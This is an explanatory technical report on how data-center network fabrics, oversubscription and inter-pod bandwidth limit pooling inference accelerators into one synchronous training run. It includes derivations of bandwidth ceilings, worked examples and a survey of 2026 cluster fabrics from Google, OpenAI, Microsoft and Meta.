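# Data-center network topology as a limit on pooling inference servers for synchronous training

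## What is a network fabric, and why does synchronous training depend on it?

AI companies keep large fleets of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of AI models, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Some of these chips train new models, and others run finished models for users, which is called inference or serving. If a company paused serving and gave all its accelerators to one training run, the wiring between them might not let them work as one machine. Accelerators in a training run must exchange results every few moments, while machines that answer separate users have little need to.

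A network fabric is the switches, cables and optical parts that join servers into a cluster. Large models normally train synchronously, meaning all accelerators combine their results before any starts the next step. The fabric is in effect part of the computer, because the chips may sit idle while data crosses it.

### One training step and one user request

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, in steps. A model copy is a set of accelerators that together hold one complete set of weights. At the start of a step, each copy takes a share of the global batch, which is all the tokens (word fragments) that the step will process. The step then runs as follows.

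1. **Forward pass.** The tokens go through the layers in order, and the model produces predictions and a loss, a number that measures how wrong they are. The data that moves between chips consists of activations, the intermediate results that one layer hands to the next. Activations leave a server if the model copy is larger than one server, but they stay within the copy.
2. **Backward pass.** Working from the last layer to the first, each copy calculates a gradient, which gives for every weight the effect of a small change on the loss. Data of the same kind as in the forward pass moves around inside the copy.
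3. **Gradient exchange.** Each copy has a gradient from its own tokens only. The copies add their gradients together and every copy receives the total. This traffic spans the whole run, however many buildings it occupies.
4. **Weight update.** Every copy applies the same total to its weights, so all copies are identical again and the next step can start.

The second and third stages can overlap. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, notes that chips can send a layer's gradients as soon as they are ready, while working on the layers before it. In the chapter's worked example, a model of 13 billion parameters trains on 4,096 TPUs with 3 million tokens per step, and each step takes about 0.3 seconds. At two bytes per number, that model's gradients come to 26 GB, and the copies of the model would have to finish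 adding them up about three times a second.

A user's request, by contrast, arrives as text over the data center's ordinary network, and software routes it to one copy of the model. That copy runs only forward passes, producing the answer token by token, and the text returns over the same network. It computes no gradients and its weights don't change, so it has nothing to send to copies answering other users. The accelerators within a copy do exchange activations, as they do in training, so serving machines need fast internal links. Some operators also have one group of accelerators read the prompt ("prefill") and another write the answer ("decode"), which requires moving the model's stored working state for that prompt from the first group to the second. *Scale-up vs. scale-out networking*, a glossary entry by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, counts request routing and some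 of these transfers as traffic that can tolerate a slower network.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, put a token at about two bytes, so the text of a request and answer totaling 10,000 tokens is only about 20 KB. A training step handles many more tokens than a request, so it is fairer to compare the data sent per token. In the 13-billion-parameter example, 26 GB of gradients over 3 million tokens is nearly 9 KB per token, more than 4,000 times as much as the text. This is an underestimate because it counts the gradients only once, and every model copy has to send its own. The ratio varies with model and batch size, but not by enough to close the gap.

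### The layers of network, from chip to building

An accelerator in a modern cluster connects to three networks. The scale-up network is the very fast set of links inside a server, a rack or a TPU pod; NVIDIA's version is NVLink and Google's is ICI. The scale-out network joins servers or racks into a larger cluster, usually over InfiniBand or Ethernet, and network engineers call its traffic "east-west". The front-end network carries user requests, storage and management traffic, which they call "north-south". *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes the same separation in Google Cloud's newest clusters, except that the front-end network there also connects different sites for very large training runs.

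NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that is in full production in 2026, shows how much bandwidth each layer has.

| Layer | What it connects | Bandwidth per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A GPU and its own memory | 19–22 TB/s |
| Scale-up (NVLink) | The 72 GPUs of a rack | 1.5–1.8 TB/s each way |
| Scale-out | Racks within a cluster | 0.2 TB/s each way |
| Front-end | The cluster and storage, management and users | 0.025 TB/s each way |

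The ranges come from two NVIDIA figures for NVLink bandwidth per GPU, 3.6 TB/s in the datasheet of June 2026 and 3 TB/s on the product page for the same rack. Vendors tend to add the two directions together, so the table halves their totals. For the two slower layers, the port list in NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* confirms that the total covers both directions. There are 144 scale-out ports of 800 Gb/s, or two per GPU, which provide 0.2 TB/s each way. The 18 front-end cards have two 400 Gb/s ports each, which provide 200 Gb/s (0.025 TB/s) per GPU each way. Adding these and doubling the sum gives 0.45 TB/s, the total that the product page lists as "bi-directional".

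Bandwidth falls by roughly a factor of ten with each layer outward. A GPU can send data to a neighbor in its rack eight or nine times as fast as to another rack, and about sixty to seventy times as fast as over the front-end network. These are port speeds, the most that a GPU can send. How much of that data reaches a distant machine depends on the switches in between.

A pod is a group of accelerators with high bandwidth among themselves and less bandwidth to anything outside. In his notes on supercomputer design, Lockwood uses the word only for the scale-up domain, which has 8 GPUs in an older server and 72 in a newer rack. He notes that Meta and others use it for any group within a larger fabric whose members can all communicate at full speed. The broader sense is more useful for pooling, because a run that spans many such groups has to cross their boundaries whatever technology they use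 internally. Lockwood also explains that scale-up domains stay small because their fastest links are short copper cables, so the GPUs must sit close together, and power and cooling then limit how many fit. A second layer of switches would take power away from the GPUs.

### Clos, rail-optimized and torus layouts

Most scale-out networks are variations on the Clos network, also called a fat-tree. Servers plug into leaf switches, leaf switches plug into spine switches, and in big clusters a third layer of core switches joins the spines. Many equal paths connect any two distant machines, so traffic can spread out and a broken link does little harm.

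The number of machines such a network can connect depends on switch radix, the number of ports on a switch. McClure, Wilson and colleagues (2026) treat 128 ports as realistic in *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance*. With switches of that size, if each leaf uses 64 ports for machines and 64 for uplinks, and each spine switch connects to 128 leaves, two layers can join 8,192 machines at full speed. A third layer raises the limit to about 524,000 but requires more switches, more optics and longer paths. Switches with more ports allow networks with fewer layers. Google's Virgo fabric has only two, and Siman-Tov and Singh give its maximum as 134,000 chips.

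Builders can save money by installing fewer uplinks. Suppose 32 servers connect to a leaf switch at 400 Gb/s each, for a total of 12,800 Gb/s, and the switch has only four 400 Gb/s uplinks, for a total of 1,600 Gb/s. The switch is oversubscribed 8:1. Servers on the same leaf can still communicate with each other at full speed, and up to four servers at a time can send data beyond the leaf at full speed. If all 32 do so at once, each gets 50 Gb/s. Oversubscription therefore works well only if the servers don't all send data beyond their leaf at the same time, but a gradient exchange makes them do exactly that. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, the network chapter of its reference design for clusters of eight-GPU Rubin servers, specifies oversubscription only for the storage leaf switches, which have two units of uplink bandwidth for every three units coming in. The fabric that links the GPUs is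 non-blocking, meaning free of oversubscription, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*.

That GPU fabric is also rail-optimized. Accelerators in the same position in different servers share a leaf switch, so the first GPUs of 72 servers form one "rail", the second GPUs form another, and so on for eight rails. Traffic within a rail crosses only one switch, while traffic between rails goes through the spine. The layout suits training because the accelerators that need to combine the same slice of a gradient usually occupy the same position in their servers. Duan and colleagues describe a cheaper "rail-only" variant that has no links between rails, so data that must change rails first crosses the fast links inside a server.

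Google's training chips use a torus for scale-up. Each chip connects directly to its neighbors in a grid, and every row wraps around into a ring. The longest route between two chips goes halfway around one ring in each dimension. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) calculate in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that this is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops for a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips. A torus can grow large without packet switches (a TPU 8t pod has 9,600 chips). It works well when chips communicate mostly with their neighbors, but less well when any chip may need to reach any other. For its serving chip, the TPU 8i, Google changed to a layout with at most seven hops.

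Bisection bandwidth measures this weakness. It is the total capacity of the links that connect the two halves of a network when it is divided at its narrowest point. Google Cloud's specification for an older chip, the TPU v6e, lists a bisection bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s for a pod of 256 chips in a two-dimensional torus. If all 128 chips in one half sent data to the other half at once, each would have 25 GB/s, although its own links can carry 400 GB/s. A non-blocking Clos network would let every chip send at the full 400 GB/s.

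McClure and colleagues calculated how quickly Clos and torus networks complete the three main communication operations of training. At larger scales, the Clos was faster for two of them and the torus was faster for the third. Their model leaves out queuing and assumes ideal links, so it is a better guide to which network is faster than to how much faster it is.

### Four ways to split the work

Those operations are called collectives because a group of accelerators takes part in each. In an all-reduce, the members add up their data and all receive the sum. A reduce-scatter also adds up the data, but each member receives only one slice of the sum. An all-gather gives every member the pieces that the others hold. In an all-to-all, every member sends different data to each of the others. The collectives a run uses depend on how engineers divide the model and the batch.

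- **Data parallelism** gives each model copy a different share of the batch. The copies combine their gradients with an all-reduce in each step.
- **Tensor parallelism** cuts the weight matrices inside each layer into slices and gives every accelerator in a small group one slice. The group must assemble activations in every layer, with an all-gather before the calculation and a reduce-scatter after it.
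- **Pipeline parallelism** places successive blocks of layers on different groups of accelerators, and activations pass from one group to the next as on an assembly line. It needs no collective, only point-to-point messages at the boundaries.
- **Expert parallelism** applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks ("experts"), and it spreads the experts over different accelerators. An all-to-all carries the tokens to their experts and another brings the results back.

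Large runs combine several of these. Engineers normally keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up domain, because the next calculation cannot start until the activations arrive and there is little other work to do in the meantime. How To Scale Your Model finds that on Google's TPU v5p, even the scale-up links become the bottleneck for most models when tensor parallelism splits them more than 8 to 16 ways. Expert parallelism belongs inside the domain for a similar reason, since its all-to-all exchange recurs in layer after layer. Duan and colleagues warn that this exchange can seriously slow training on a poor network.

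Pipeline and data parallelism are the two kinds used between pods. Pipeline stages exchange little data, but some accelerators sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. Data parallelism moves a lot of data, but it does so during the backward pass, so much of the transfer can overlap with computation. In sharded data parallelism, each accelerator stores only part of the weights and fetches the rest just before use. This saves memory but, according to Duan and colleagues, raises traffic by half. TPU training usually uses sharded data parallelism or tensor parallelism within a pod and plain data parallelism between pods.

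A run arranged like this leaves most possible connections unused. Lockwood, in *networking for LLM training*, attributes at least 75% of the traffic to tensor parallelism, which runs between fewer than 0.04% of processor pairs. Duan and colleagues cite an analysis of 175-billion-parameter models in which 99% of GPU pairs exchanged no traffic. Pooled pods would thus need enough bandwidth on the paths that the gradients take, but not full bandwidth between every pair of machines. How much is enough depends on the model and the batch.

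### Why the slowest link sets the pace

An all-reduce finishes only when the last contribution arrives. If 99 pods can finish their part of the exchange in one second and the hundredth needs three, the sum is ready after three seconds, and the accelerators in all 100 pods wait for it. Overlapping communication with calculation can hide some of this delay, because a slow link adds no time if its transfer ends before the calculation running alongside it. If the transfer takes longer than the calculation, every accelerator waits for the difference.

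A single slow machine, or straggler, can also throttle an entire cluster, according to Siman-Tov and Singh, and Duan and colleagues write that one hang leaves all GPUs idle. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, counts network stalls, like hardware failures, as time when a cluster is not training. The risk of a slow step grows with cluster size. If each of 10,000 machines has a one-in-10,000 chance of being slow in a given step, and the chances are independent, about 63% of steps will contain at least one slow machine. The same fault rate would barely affect a serving fleet, because a slow machine there delays only the users whose requests it handles. In a pooled training run, a pod whose uplink has low enough bandwidth can slow the others so much that the run would go faster without it.

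## How much data must pass between pods in each training step?

A slow link between pods does not delay training if the gradient exchange finishes before the backward pass does. In the simplest case, whether it finishes in time depends on only a few quantities, because model size and pod size cancel out.

### One model copy per pod

Suppose each pod holds one copy of a dense model, in which every token uses every weight. The backward pass takes about four arithmetic operations (FLOP) per weight per token, twice as many as the forward pass. If the model has P weights and the pod processes T tokens of each batch on M accelerators, each performing c operations per second, the backward pass lasts about 4PT/(Mc) seconds.

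Meanwhile, the pod has to send its gradients, which total 2P bytes at two bytes each. An all-reduce moves them about twice, once to compute the sum and once to distribute it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, show that with R participants, each must receive at least 2(R − 1)/R numbers per gradient, which is close to two when R is large. If each of the M accelerators can send w bytes per second to other pods and they share the work equally, the exchange takes 4P/(Mw) seconds.

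The exchange stays hidden if it takes no longer than the backward pass. P and M appear on both sides and drop out, which leaves

T ≥ c/w

How To Scale Your Model derives the same condition for Google's TPU v5p. Each chip performs about 4.46 × 10^14 operations per second and has 6.25 GB/s of Ethernet bandwidth to other pods, so a pod needs at least 71,360 tokens per step. The textbook calls this minimum fairly easy to meet. In its example, two pods share a batch of 2 million tokens, so each pod processes fourteen times that many.

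A TPU v5p pod can easily meet the minimum batch of 71,360 tokens because it can have 8,960 chips, so each chip needs only about eight tokens. The minimum doesn't depend on pod size, so a rack of 72 chips with the same speed and links would also need 71,360 tokens, or about 990 per chip. Splitting 8,960 chips into 124 such racks would raise the smallest workable batch from about 71,000 tokens to almost 9 million.

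### Mixture-of-experts models and larger copies

For a mixture-of-experts model, call the total number of weights P and the number that each token uses A. The backward pass now takes 4A operations per token instead of 4P. The gradient exchange doesn't shrink, because a batch of many tokens reaches all the experts and every weight receives a gradient. The condition becomes

tokens per model copy ≥ (P/A) × (c/w)

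DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 685 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's training software. It therefore needs about 18 times as many tokens per copy as a dense model would on the same hardware. *How to Think About GPUs*, another chapter of the Google DeepMind textbook, instead uses the number of experts divided by the number each token uses, which gives 32 for DeepSeek-V3. P/A is lower because every token also passes through layers that have no experts.

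A copy need not fit in one pod. If it spans k pods, its tokens are shared among kM accelerators, which also have kM links to the outside, so the condition per copy stays as it was. For a pool of N accelerators there are N/(kM) copies, and each gets GkM/N tokens from a global batch of G. Putting this into the condition and solving for N gives the largest pool in which the exchange stays hidden:

N = kMGwA/(Pc)

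In the formula, GwA/(Pc) is the number of copies the network can support, and kM is the number of accelerators in each copy. Even when the network limits the number of copies, a pool can still grow if each copy uses more accelerators.

*How to Think About GPUs* calculates that training Llama 3 on 16,000 NVIDIA H100s by splitting only the batch would have required about 40 million tokens per step. Meta used 16 million, but it spread each copy of the model over 128 GPUs in 16 servers. Each of the 128 copies then had about 125,000 tokens per step, above the minimum of about 20,000.

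### A worked example

The figures below are an original calculation from the formula, not measurements of a real pool.

| Quantity | Value | Why this value |
|---|---|---|
| M, accelerators per pod | 72 | One NVL72 rack |
| k, pods per copy | 1 or 10 | |
| G, global batch | 60 million tokens | DeepSeek-V3 used 62.9 million |
| P/A, total over active parameters | 20 | DeepSeek-V3 has about 18 |
| c, usable speed per accelerator | 10^15 FLOP/s | NVIDIA's GB200 reached 1.05 × 10^15 on DeepSeek-V3 |
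| w, bandwidth between pods per accelerator | 50 or 3.125 GB/s | 400 or 25 Gb/s |

The DeepSeek batch of 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens comes from *How to Think About GPUs*. The speed comes from the benchmarks in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, where the newer GB300 reached 1.23 × 10^15. The lower bandwidth is what 16:1 oversubscription would leave of 400 Gb/s, a steep ratio chosen to represent a low-bandwidth link.

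At 400 Gb/s, c/w is 20,000, so each copy needs 20 × 20,000 = 400,000 tokens, which rises to 6.4 million at 25 Gb/s.

| Bandwidth per accelerator | Tokens needed per copy | Copies | Ceiling, k = 1 | Ceiling, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 400,000 | 150 | 10,800 accelerators | 108,000 accelerators |
| 25 Gb/s | 6.4 million | 9.4 | 675 accelerators | 6,750 accelerators |

Faster chips don't raise the maximum total speed of such a pool. Since c is in the denominator, doubling chip speed halves the number of accelerators at which the network becomes the limit, so the pool's total speed at that point stays the same. For k = 1 and 400 Gb/s, that total is about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Reaching it would take about 29,000 accelerators running at 3.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the H100's speed in the same benchmarks.

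### What happens beyond the ceiling

When a pool exceeds its ceiling, training still runs, but the accelerators spend time waiting for communication. According to *All About Rooflines* in How To Scale Your Model, a piece of work takes at least the longer of its computing time and communication time, if the two overlap perfectly, and at most their sum, if they don't overlap at all.

Applying these bounds to the backward pass shows how quickly the returns from adding copies diminish. If the batch size is fixed, adding copies leaves each with fewer tokens to process, so computing time falls, but the exchange takes as long as before. Speeds in the table are relative to a pool exactly at its ceiling with perfect overlap, which has a speed of 1.

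| Size of pool, relative to ceiling | Speed, perfect overlap | Speed, no overlap | Computing power used, perfect overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00 | 0.60 | 100% |
| 2× | 1.20 | 0.86 | 60% |
| 4× | 1.33 | 1.09 | 33% |
| 10× | 1.43 | 1.30 | 14% |

The speed never exceeds 1.5 in either case, because a step can't be shorter than the exchange. A pool of 10,800 accelerators with 25 Gb/s each and one rack per copy would be sixteen times its ceiling. It would train only about 1.45 times as fast as a pool of 675, leaving more than 90% of its computing power unused.

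Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a gentler decline. In their model, a run limited by bandwidth still speeds up as the cluster grows, but the share of computing power in use falls as the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. By the cube-root rule, eight times as many GPUs would give four times the speed. The decline is gentler because they let every kind of parallelism grow together, so the copies get larger as well as more numerous. A company that pools racks would need to do the same, which means moving more than gradients between them.

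### How much the assumptions matter

The formula assumes that the exchange fully overlaps with the backward pass. Some schedules do better because they can also send finished weights during the next forward pass. If the exchange could use the whole step, all four ceilings would rise by half. Pipelined copies tend to do worse. They split their share of the batch into microbatches, and a stage can't send its gradients until the last microbatch has passed through it, as *How to Think About GPUs* points out. By then, there is no computation left to overlap with much of the exchange.

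It also assumes two bytes per gradient. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* budgets 1,620 GB for the gradients of a 405-billion-parameter model, or four bytes per gradient. Sending four-byte gradients would halve the ceilings.

The bandwidth w must be the rate the network sustains between pods during an all-reduce, which can be well below the port speed even without oversubscription. Inside an eight-GPU H100 server, where each GPU nominally has 450 GB/s, *How to Think About GPUs* puts the practical maximum at about 370 GB/s. A 58 MB piece of the gradient reaches only about 150 GB/s. Switches that sum the gradients themselves could in theory almost halve the traffic, but in practice they improve throughput by about 30%.

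A small correction works in the other direction, because the exact traffic factor is 2(R − 1)/R, not 2. The network therefore supports one more copy than the formula allows. One more copy hardly matters when there are 150, but it raises the smallest ceiling in the example from 675 to about 750.

The ceilings could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and they are more likely too high than too low. The two bandwidths differ by a factor of sixteen, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any one of the four numbers.

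### When a copy spans several pods

Larger copies raise the ceiling, but some of the traffic inside a copy must then cross between pods. The amount depends on how the work is split. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the total data sent per step for each way of splitting it. Here d is the length of the activation vector that represents one token between layers, f is the inner width of a layer and L is the number of layers.

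| Method | Numbers sent per step, whole run | Grows with the batch? |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, R copies | 2P(R − 1) | No |
| Pipeline parallelism, S stages | 2Gd(S − 1) | Yes |
| Expert parallelism, X groups | 2Gd(L − 1)(X − 1)/X | Yes |
| Tensor parallelism, T slices | about 8GL√(dfT) | Yes |

The expert-parallelism formula applies to models that send each token to a single expert, so it underestimates traffic for most current models. A larger batch reduces traffic per token for data parallelism, but not for the other three methods.

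In a pipeline with one stage per pod, a token's activations cross each boundary once in the forward pass, and a gradient of the same size returns in the backward pass. In DeepSeek-V3, these activations are a vector of 7,168 numbers, or 14,336 bytes. In the example with k = 10 and 400 Gb/s, for a model with 37 billion active and 740 billion total parameters, a copy's 400,000 tokens come to 5.7 GB per boundary in each direction. A rack can send that in 1.6 milliseconds, while its share of the gradient exchange takes 82 milliseconds, so the pipeline traffic is small enough to ignore.

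At 25 Gb/s, each copy has 6.4 million tokens, and a rack in the middle of the pipeline needs 0.8 seconds to send activations onward and gradients back. The gradient exchange between copies takes another 1.3 seconds over the same links. Together these transfers take about 2.1 seconds, while the step has only 2.0 seconds of computation. The links would be the bottleneck even if traffic could flow throughout the step, so the ceiling of 6,750 is at least a tenth too high.

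Spreading a layer's experts over several pods requires much more traffic between pods. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with experts, and each needs two all-to-alls, which makes 116 exchanges in the forward pass and another 116 in the backward pass. Even if only one vector per token crossed between pods in each exchange, the traffic would be 3.3 MB per token, or 116 times that of a pipeline boundary. Sending it would take about 30% as long as the computation for that token at 400 Gb/s, and almost five times as long at 25 Gb/s.

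The real figure is often higher, since each token goes to eight experts that may be in different places. Lockwood's note *expert parallelism* estimates 54 GB of this traffic per GPU in one forward pass of DeepSeek-V3 and another 54 GB in the backward pass. This estimate doesn't account for DeepSeek's routing restriction, which reduced the traffic by keeping each token's experts on at most four servers.

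*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that sending tokens to their experts across 64 GPUs took 0.7 milliseconds within one GB200 rack and 4.6 milliseconds across eight H100 servers. Before optimization, expert traffic took around 20% of training time when it stayed on NVLink and 40–60% when it crossed between servers. Engineers then overlapped most of this traffic with other work, bringing the part left exposed on H100s below 5%, but reserving part of each chip for communication made its matrix arithmetic about 20% less efficient. Expert parallelism across pods is therefore workable on a fast scale-out network, but there is little prospect of hiding the traffic when it takes several times as long as the computation.

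The better plan for pooled racks is to keep each layer's experts inside one rack and join the racks as pipeline stages. Each copy of the model in the example uses 720 accelerators, which has precedent, since DeepSeek trained V3 with two copies of 1,024 GPUs each. But k can't rise indefinitely, because a simple pipeline of S stages with m microbatches leaves its accelerators idle for a fraction (S − 1)/(S − 1 + m) of the time, which is 31% for 10 stages and 20 microbatches. More microbatches reduce the idle time but make each one smaller. In NVIDIA's tests, DeepSeek-V3's experts already receive only about 128 tokens at a time, far below the thousands needed to keep the chips fully busy. Newer schedules can remove nearly all the idle time with about twice as many microbatches as stages, but they need more memory and more complicated code.

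### Why the global batch cannot grow without limit

The ceiling is proportional to G, so a batch of 600 million tokens would allow ten times as many accelerators as one of 60 million. But the model would learn little from the extra tokens. Each batch gives an estimate of the gradient, which is noisy when the batch is small and improves as tokens are added. Once the estimate is precise, the information in further tokens is mostly redundant.

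The point at which the returns begin to fall off sharply is called the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe it with a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018. If the largest possible improvement from one step is Δ, a batch of b tokens achieves

Δ/(1 + b_crit/b)

At the critical batch size, each step makes half of the maximum possible progress. At four times that size, it makes 80%. That is 1.6 times as much progress per step, but each step processes four times as many tokens, so the run needs 2.5 times the computation to reach the same result. A company with idle accelerators might accept this, but the benefit is limited because no batch size can more than double the progress per step made at the critical size.

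The critical batch size for a frontier model is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* cites a fit by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that puts it at 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens for a run of D tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) attributes to them a fit with the same exponent but a constant of 22.91. For a run of 15 trillion tokens, the length of Llama 3's, the two versions give 28 million and 36 million tokens. A batch of 60 million tokens would be critical only for a run of roughly 45 to 80 trillion. These estimates are long extrapolations. The 2025 paper applied the rule to runs of at most 152 billion tokens, about a hundredth the length of Llama 3's, and kept its batches 20% below the rule's value for safety.

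If the fit holds at this scale, the worked example's batch of 60 million tokens is large for a run of ordinary length, and halving it would halve every ceiling. But developers do use batches this large, since DeepSeek used a slightly larger one.

Training a bigger model may not help much either. According to *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), the relationship between batch size and the number of steps depends on the number of training tokens and hardly at all on model size. By the fit above, ten times as many tokens would allow a batch about three times as large. The critical batch size also rises during a run, as *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found with the open OLMo models. A pool that is the right size late in training may therefore be too large at the start, when the model can use only smaller batches efficiently.

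### What latency adds

Bandwidth determines how long a large transfer takes, but even the smallest message also takes some time to arrive, and wider links don't reduce this delay, called latency. McClure and colleagues assume a latency of one microsecond per link and at most six links between any two machines in a three-layer Clos network. Passing gradients around a ring of 150 copies takes 298 messages in sequence, so latency would add just under 2 milliseconds. In the example with one rack per copy and 400 Gb/s, the gradient transfer itself takes about 820 milliseconds.

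Latency matters more inside a copy of the model, because layers must run one after another. Epoch AI assumes that each matrix multiplication has to wait at least 9 microseconds for the chip and the network. A model with 120 layers and two multiplications per layer in each of the forward and backward passes would therefore need at least 4.3 milliseconds per step. The steps in the worked example contain between 0.12 and 20 seconds of computation, so bandwidth becomes the limit long before latency does.

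Epoch AI calculated that, in its main scenario for a dense model trained in three months, data movement begins to reduce the use of the chips substantially at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and latency makes runs beyond about 2 × 10^31 FLOP impossible. A company can exceed a bandwidth limit by buying more chips and using them less efficiently, but that doesn't work for the latency limit. When Epoch AI published this in 2024, the largest known run had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

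These limits depend heavily on batch size. Epoch AI's latency estimate uses a batch of 4 million tokens. In its formula, the largest possible model grows in proportion to the batch, and the compute needed to train that model grows with the square of the batch. Using DeepSeek-V3's batch of 60 million tokens would therefore raise the latency limit by a factor of 225 if nothing else changed. Using the fit by Zhang and colleagues, Epoch AI raises the training compute at which efficiency falls from 2 × 10^28 FLOP to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. These estimates assume good networks throughout the cluster. Pods connected by low-bandwidth links would become inefficient with much less training compute.

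### Synchronizing less often

The copies could also exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each copy trains alone for H steps, then the copies combine their weight changes and continue from the shared result. This reduces the average traffic per accelerator from 4P/(kM) bytes per step to 4P/(kMH). In the pool of 10,800 accelerators with 25 Gb/s each and one rack per copy, an exchange takes about 13 seconds and the computation for a step takes 1.2 seconds. With H = 100, the exchange adds 0.13 seconds to the average step, so the pool loses about a tenth of its time instead of nine tenths. But the run is no longer fully synchronous, because accelerators start new steps before they have combined their gradients. The copies have different weights between exchanges, so their H separate steps are not equivalent to H steps on the whole global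 batch, and the copies can drift further apart as H grows. Experiments are needed to find how much this harms learning. Epoch AI's limits exclude methods that alter gradient descent in this way, but anyone designing a bandwidth cap to prevent training would have to account for them.

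## How much network do large training runs use in practice?

In the largest training clusters of 2026, most accelerators can reach any other on the same fabric at or near full port speed. Builders who economize tend to cut bandwidth at the top of the network, between groups of several thousand accelerators. This seems to slow training only a little as long as the groups are large, though much of the evidence is indirect.

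### Fabrics in use in 2026

Google's Virgo fabric connects over 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or about fourteen pods of 9,600. Gupta and Mugazambi give its bisection bandwidth, the capacity between two halves of the network, as up to 47 petabits per second (Pb/s). If that figure counts one direction only, the 67,000 chips in each half would have about 700 Gb/s each for traffic to the other half. If it counts both directions, they would have about 350 Gb/s each way, which is the safer figure to use.

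Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, describe the networks of OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training clusters. They note that a current 51.2 Tb/s switch has only 64 ports at 800 Gb/s, the port speed of a recent GPU. Three layers of such switches can join about 65,000 GPUs at full speed, too few for a cluster of 100,000.

The engineers split each GPU's connection into eight 100 Gb/s links and build eight parallel networks, called planes, each of which reaches every GPU. At that link speed the same switch has 512 ports, so two layers of switches are enough for 131,072 GPUs. This design needs two thirds of the optics and three fifths of the switches that a three-layer network at full bandwidth would need. Some of the clusters have four planes with 200 Gb/s links instead.

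Even when a network has enough links, traffic may not use them evenly. Ordinary Ethernet assigns each data flow to one path, so two large flows can share a link while others stay empty. In the OpenAI and Microsoft clusters, network cards spread the packets of a single transfer over a hundred or more paths and stop using any path that loses packets. In a test between two machines, Araujo and colleagues measured about 770 of the nominal 800 Gb/s, whether or not the traffic crossed the upper layer. With 42,000 GPUs exchanging data with their neighbors at once, throughput reached 92 GB/s per network card, out of a possible 100. OpenAI has run a production job of 50,000 GPUs on a network of this kind, and Araujo and colleagues also report a pretraining job of 75,000.

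Other companies have moved in the same direction. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's Ethernet design for training clusters. The design is typically non-blocking and now connects over a million GPUs across tens of customers' clusters. Its newest version has four planes. Oracle's *Introduction* to its Acceleron network describes a similar multi-plane layout, with two layers of switches instead of three in most deployments.

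Meta's current fabrics include both full-bandwidth and oversubscribed designs. *OCP Summit 2025* (Meta, 2025) describes a non-blocking fabric that connects 18,000 GPUs, enough to fill a data center building. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) introduces the Flattened Planar Fabric, a multi-plane design for larger clusters with lower latency, and switches with twice the previous capacity.

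Meta connects buildings through an additional layer of switches, which it calls backend aggregation. Its Prometheus cluster, planned for one gigawatt, will use this layer to connect several buildings. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) reports a typical oversubscription of about 4.5:1 between a building's fabric and the aggregation layer, and 4.98:1 in one example. If each GPU has a 400 Gb/s port, 4.5:1 leaves it 89 Gb/s for traffic to other buildings. Links between a pair of regions carry 16–48 Pb/s. Meta gives no training speed for jobs that cross these links, so the ratio shows what its engineers consider acceptable but gives little indication of how much the oversubscription slows training.

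### Oversubscription between large pods

An older Meta cluster, built for 24,000 GPUs and in use by 2024, had eight pods with full bandwidth inside each and 7:1 oversubscription between them. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 of the cluster's H100s, which required at least six pods. Duan and colleagues report that the run achieved 38–41% model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed used for the model's own calculations.

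That is a respectable figure for a run of this size, but there is no matching run at full bandwidth to compare it with. A calculation suggests that full bandwidth would have made little difference. GPUs in a pod can add up their gradients first and exchange only the sum with other pods. Each pod then sends one set of gradients, however many copies of the model it holds, and all its GPUs share the sending. The bandwidth condition from the previous section therefore applies twice. Each copy needs enough tokens for the bandwidth inside the pod, and each pod needs enough tokens for the bandwidth between pods.

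With 400 Gb/s ports, 7:1 oversubscription leaves each GPU about 57 Gb/s, or 7.1 GB/s. An H100 at 40% of its peak performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so a pod needs about 56,000 tokens per step for computation to take as long as the exchange between pods. Llama 3 used a batch of 16 million tokens, or about 3 million per pod, which is more than fifty times that minimum. The exchange would take less than 0.1 seconds of a step lasting about six seconds. Even if it did not overlap with computation, it would slow training by little more than 1%.

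Alibaba's engineers accepted a higher oversubscription ratio, 15:1 between pods of about 15,000 GPUs, in HPN, a training network they described in 2024. They planned for mainly pipeline traffic between pods. Each GPU has about 27 Gb/s to other pods. In the previous section's example, a similar bandwidth of 25 Gb/s would limit a pool of single racks to 675 accelerators, but with pods as large as Alibaba's, the same bandwidth per GPU would allow a far larger pool.

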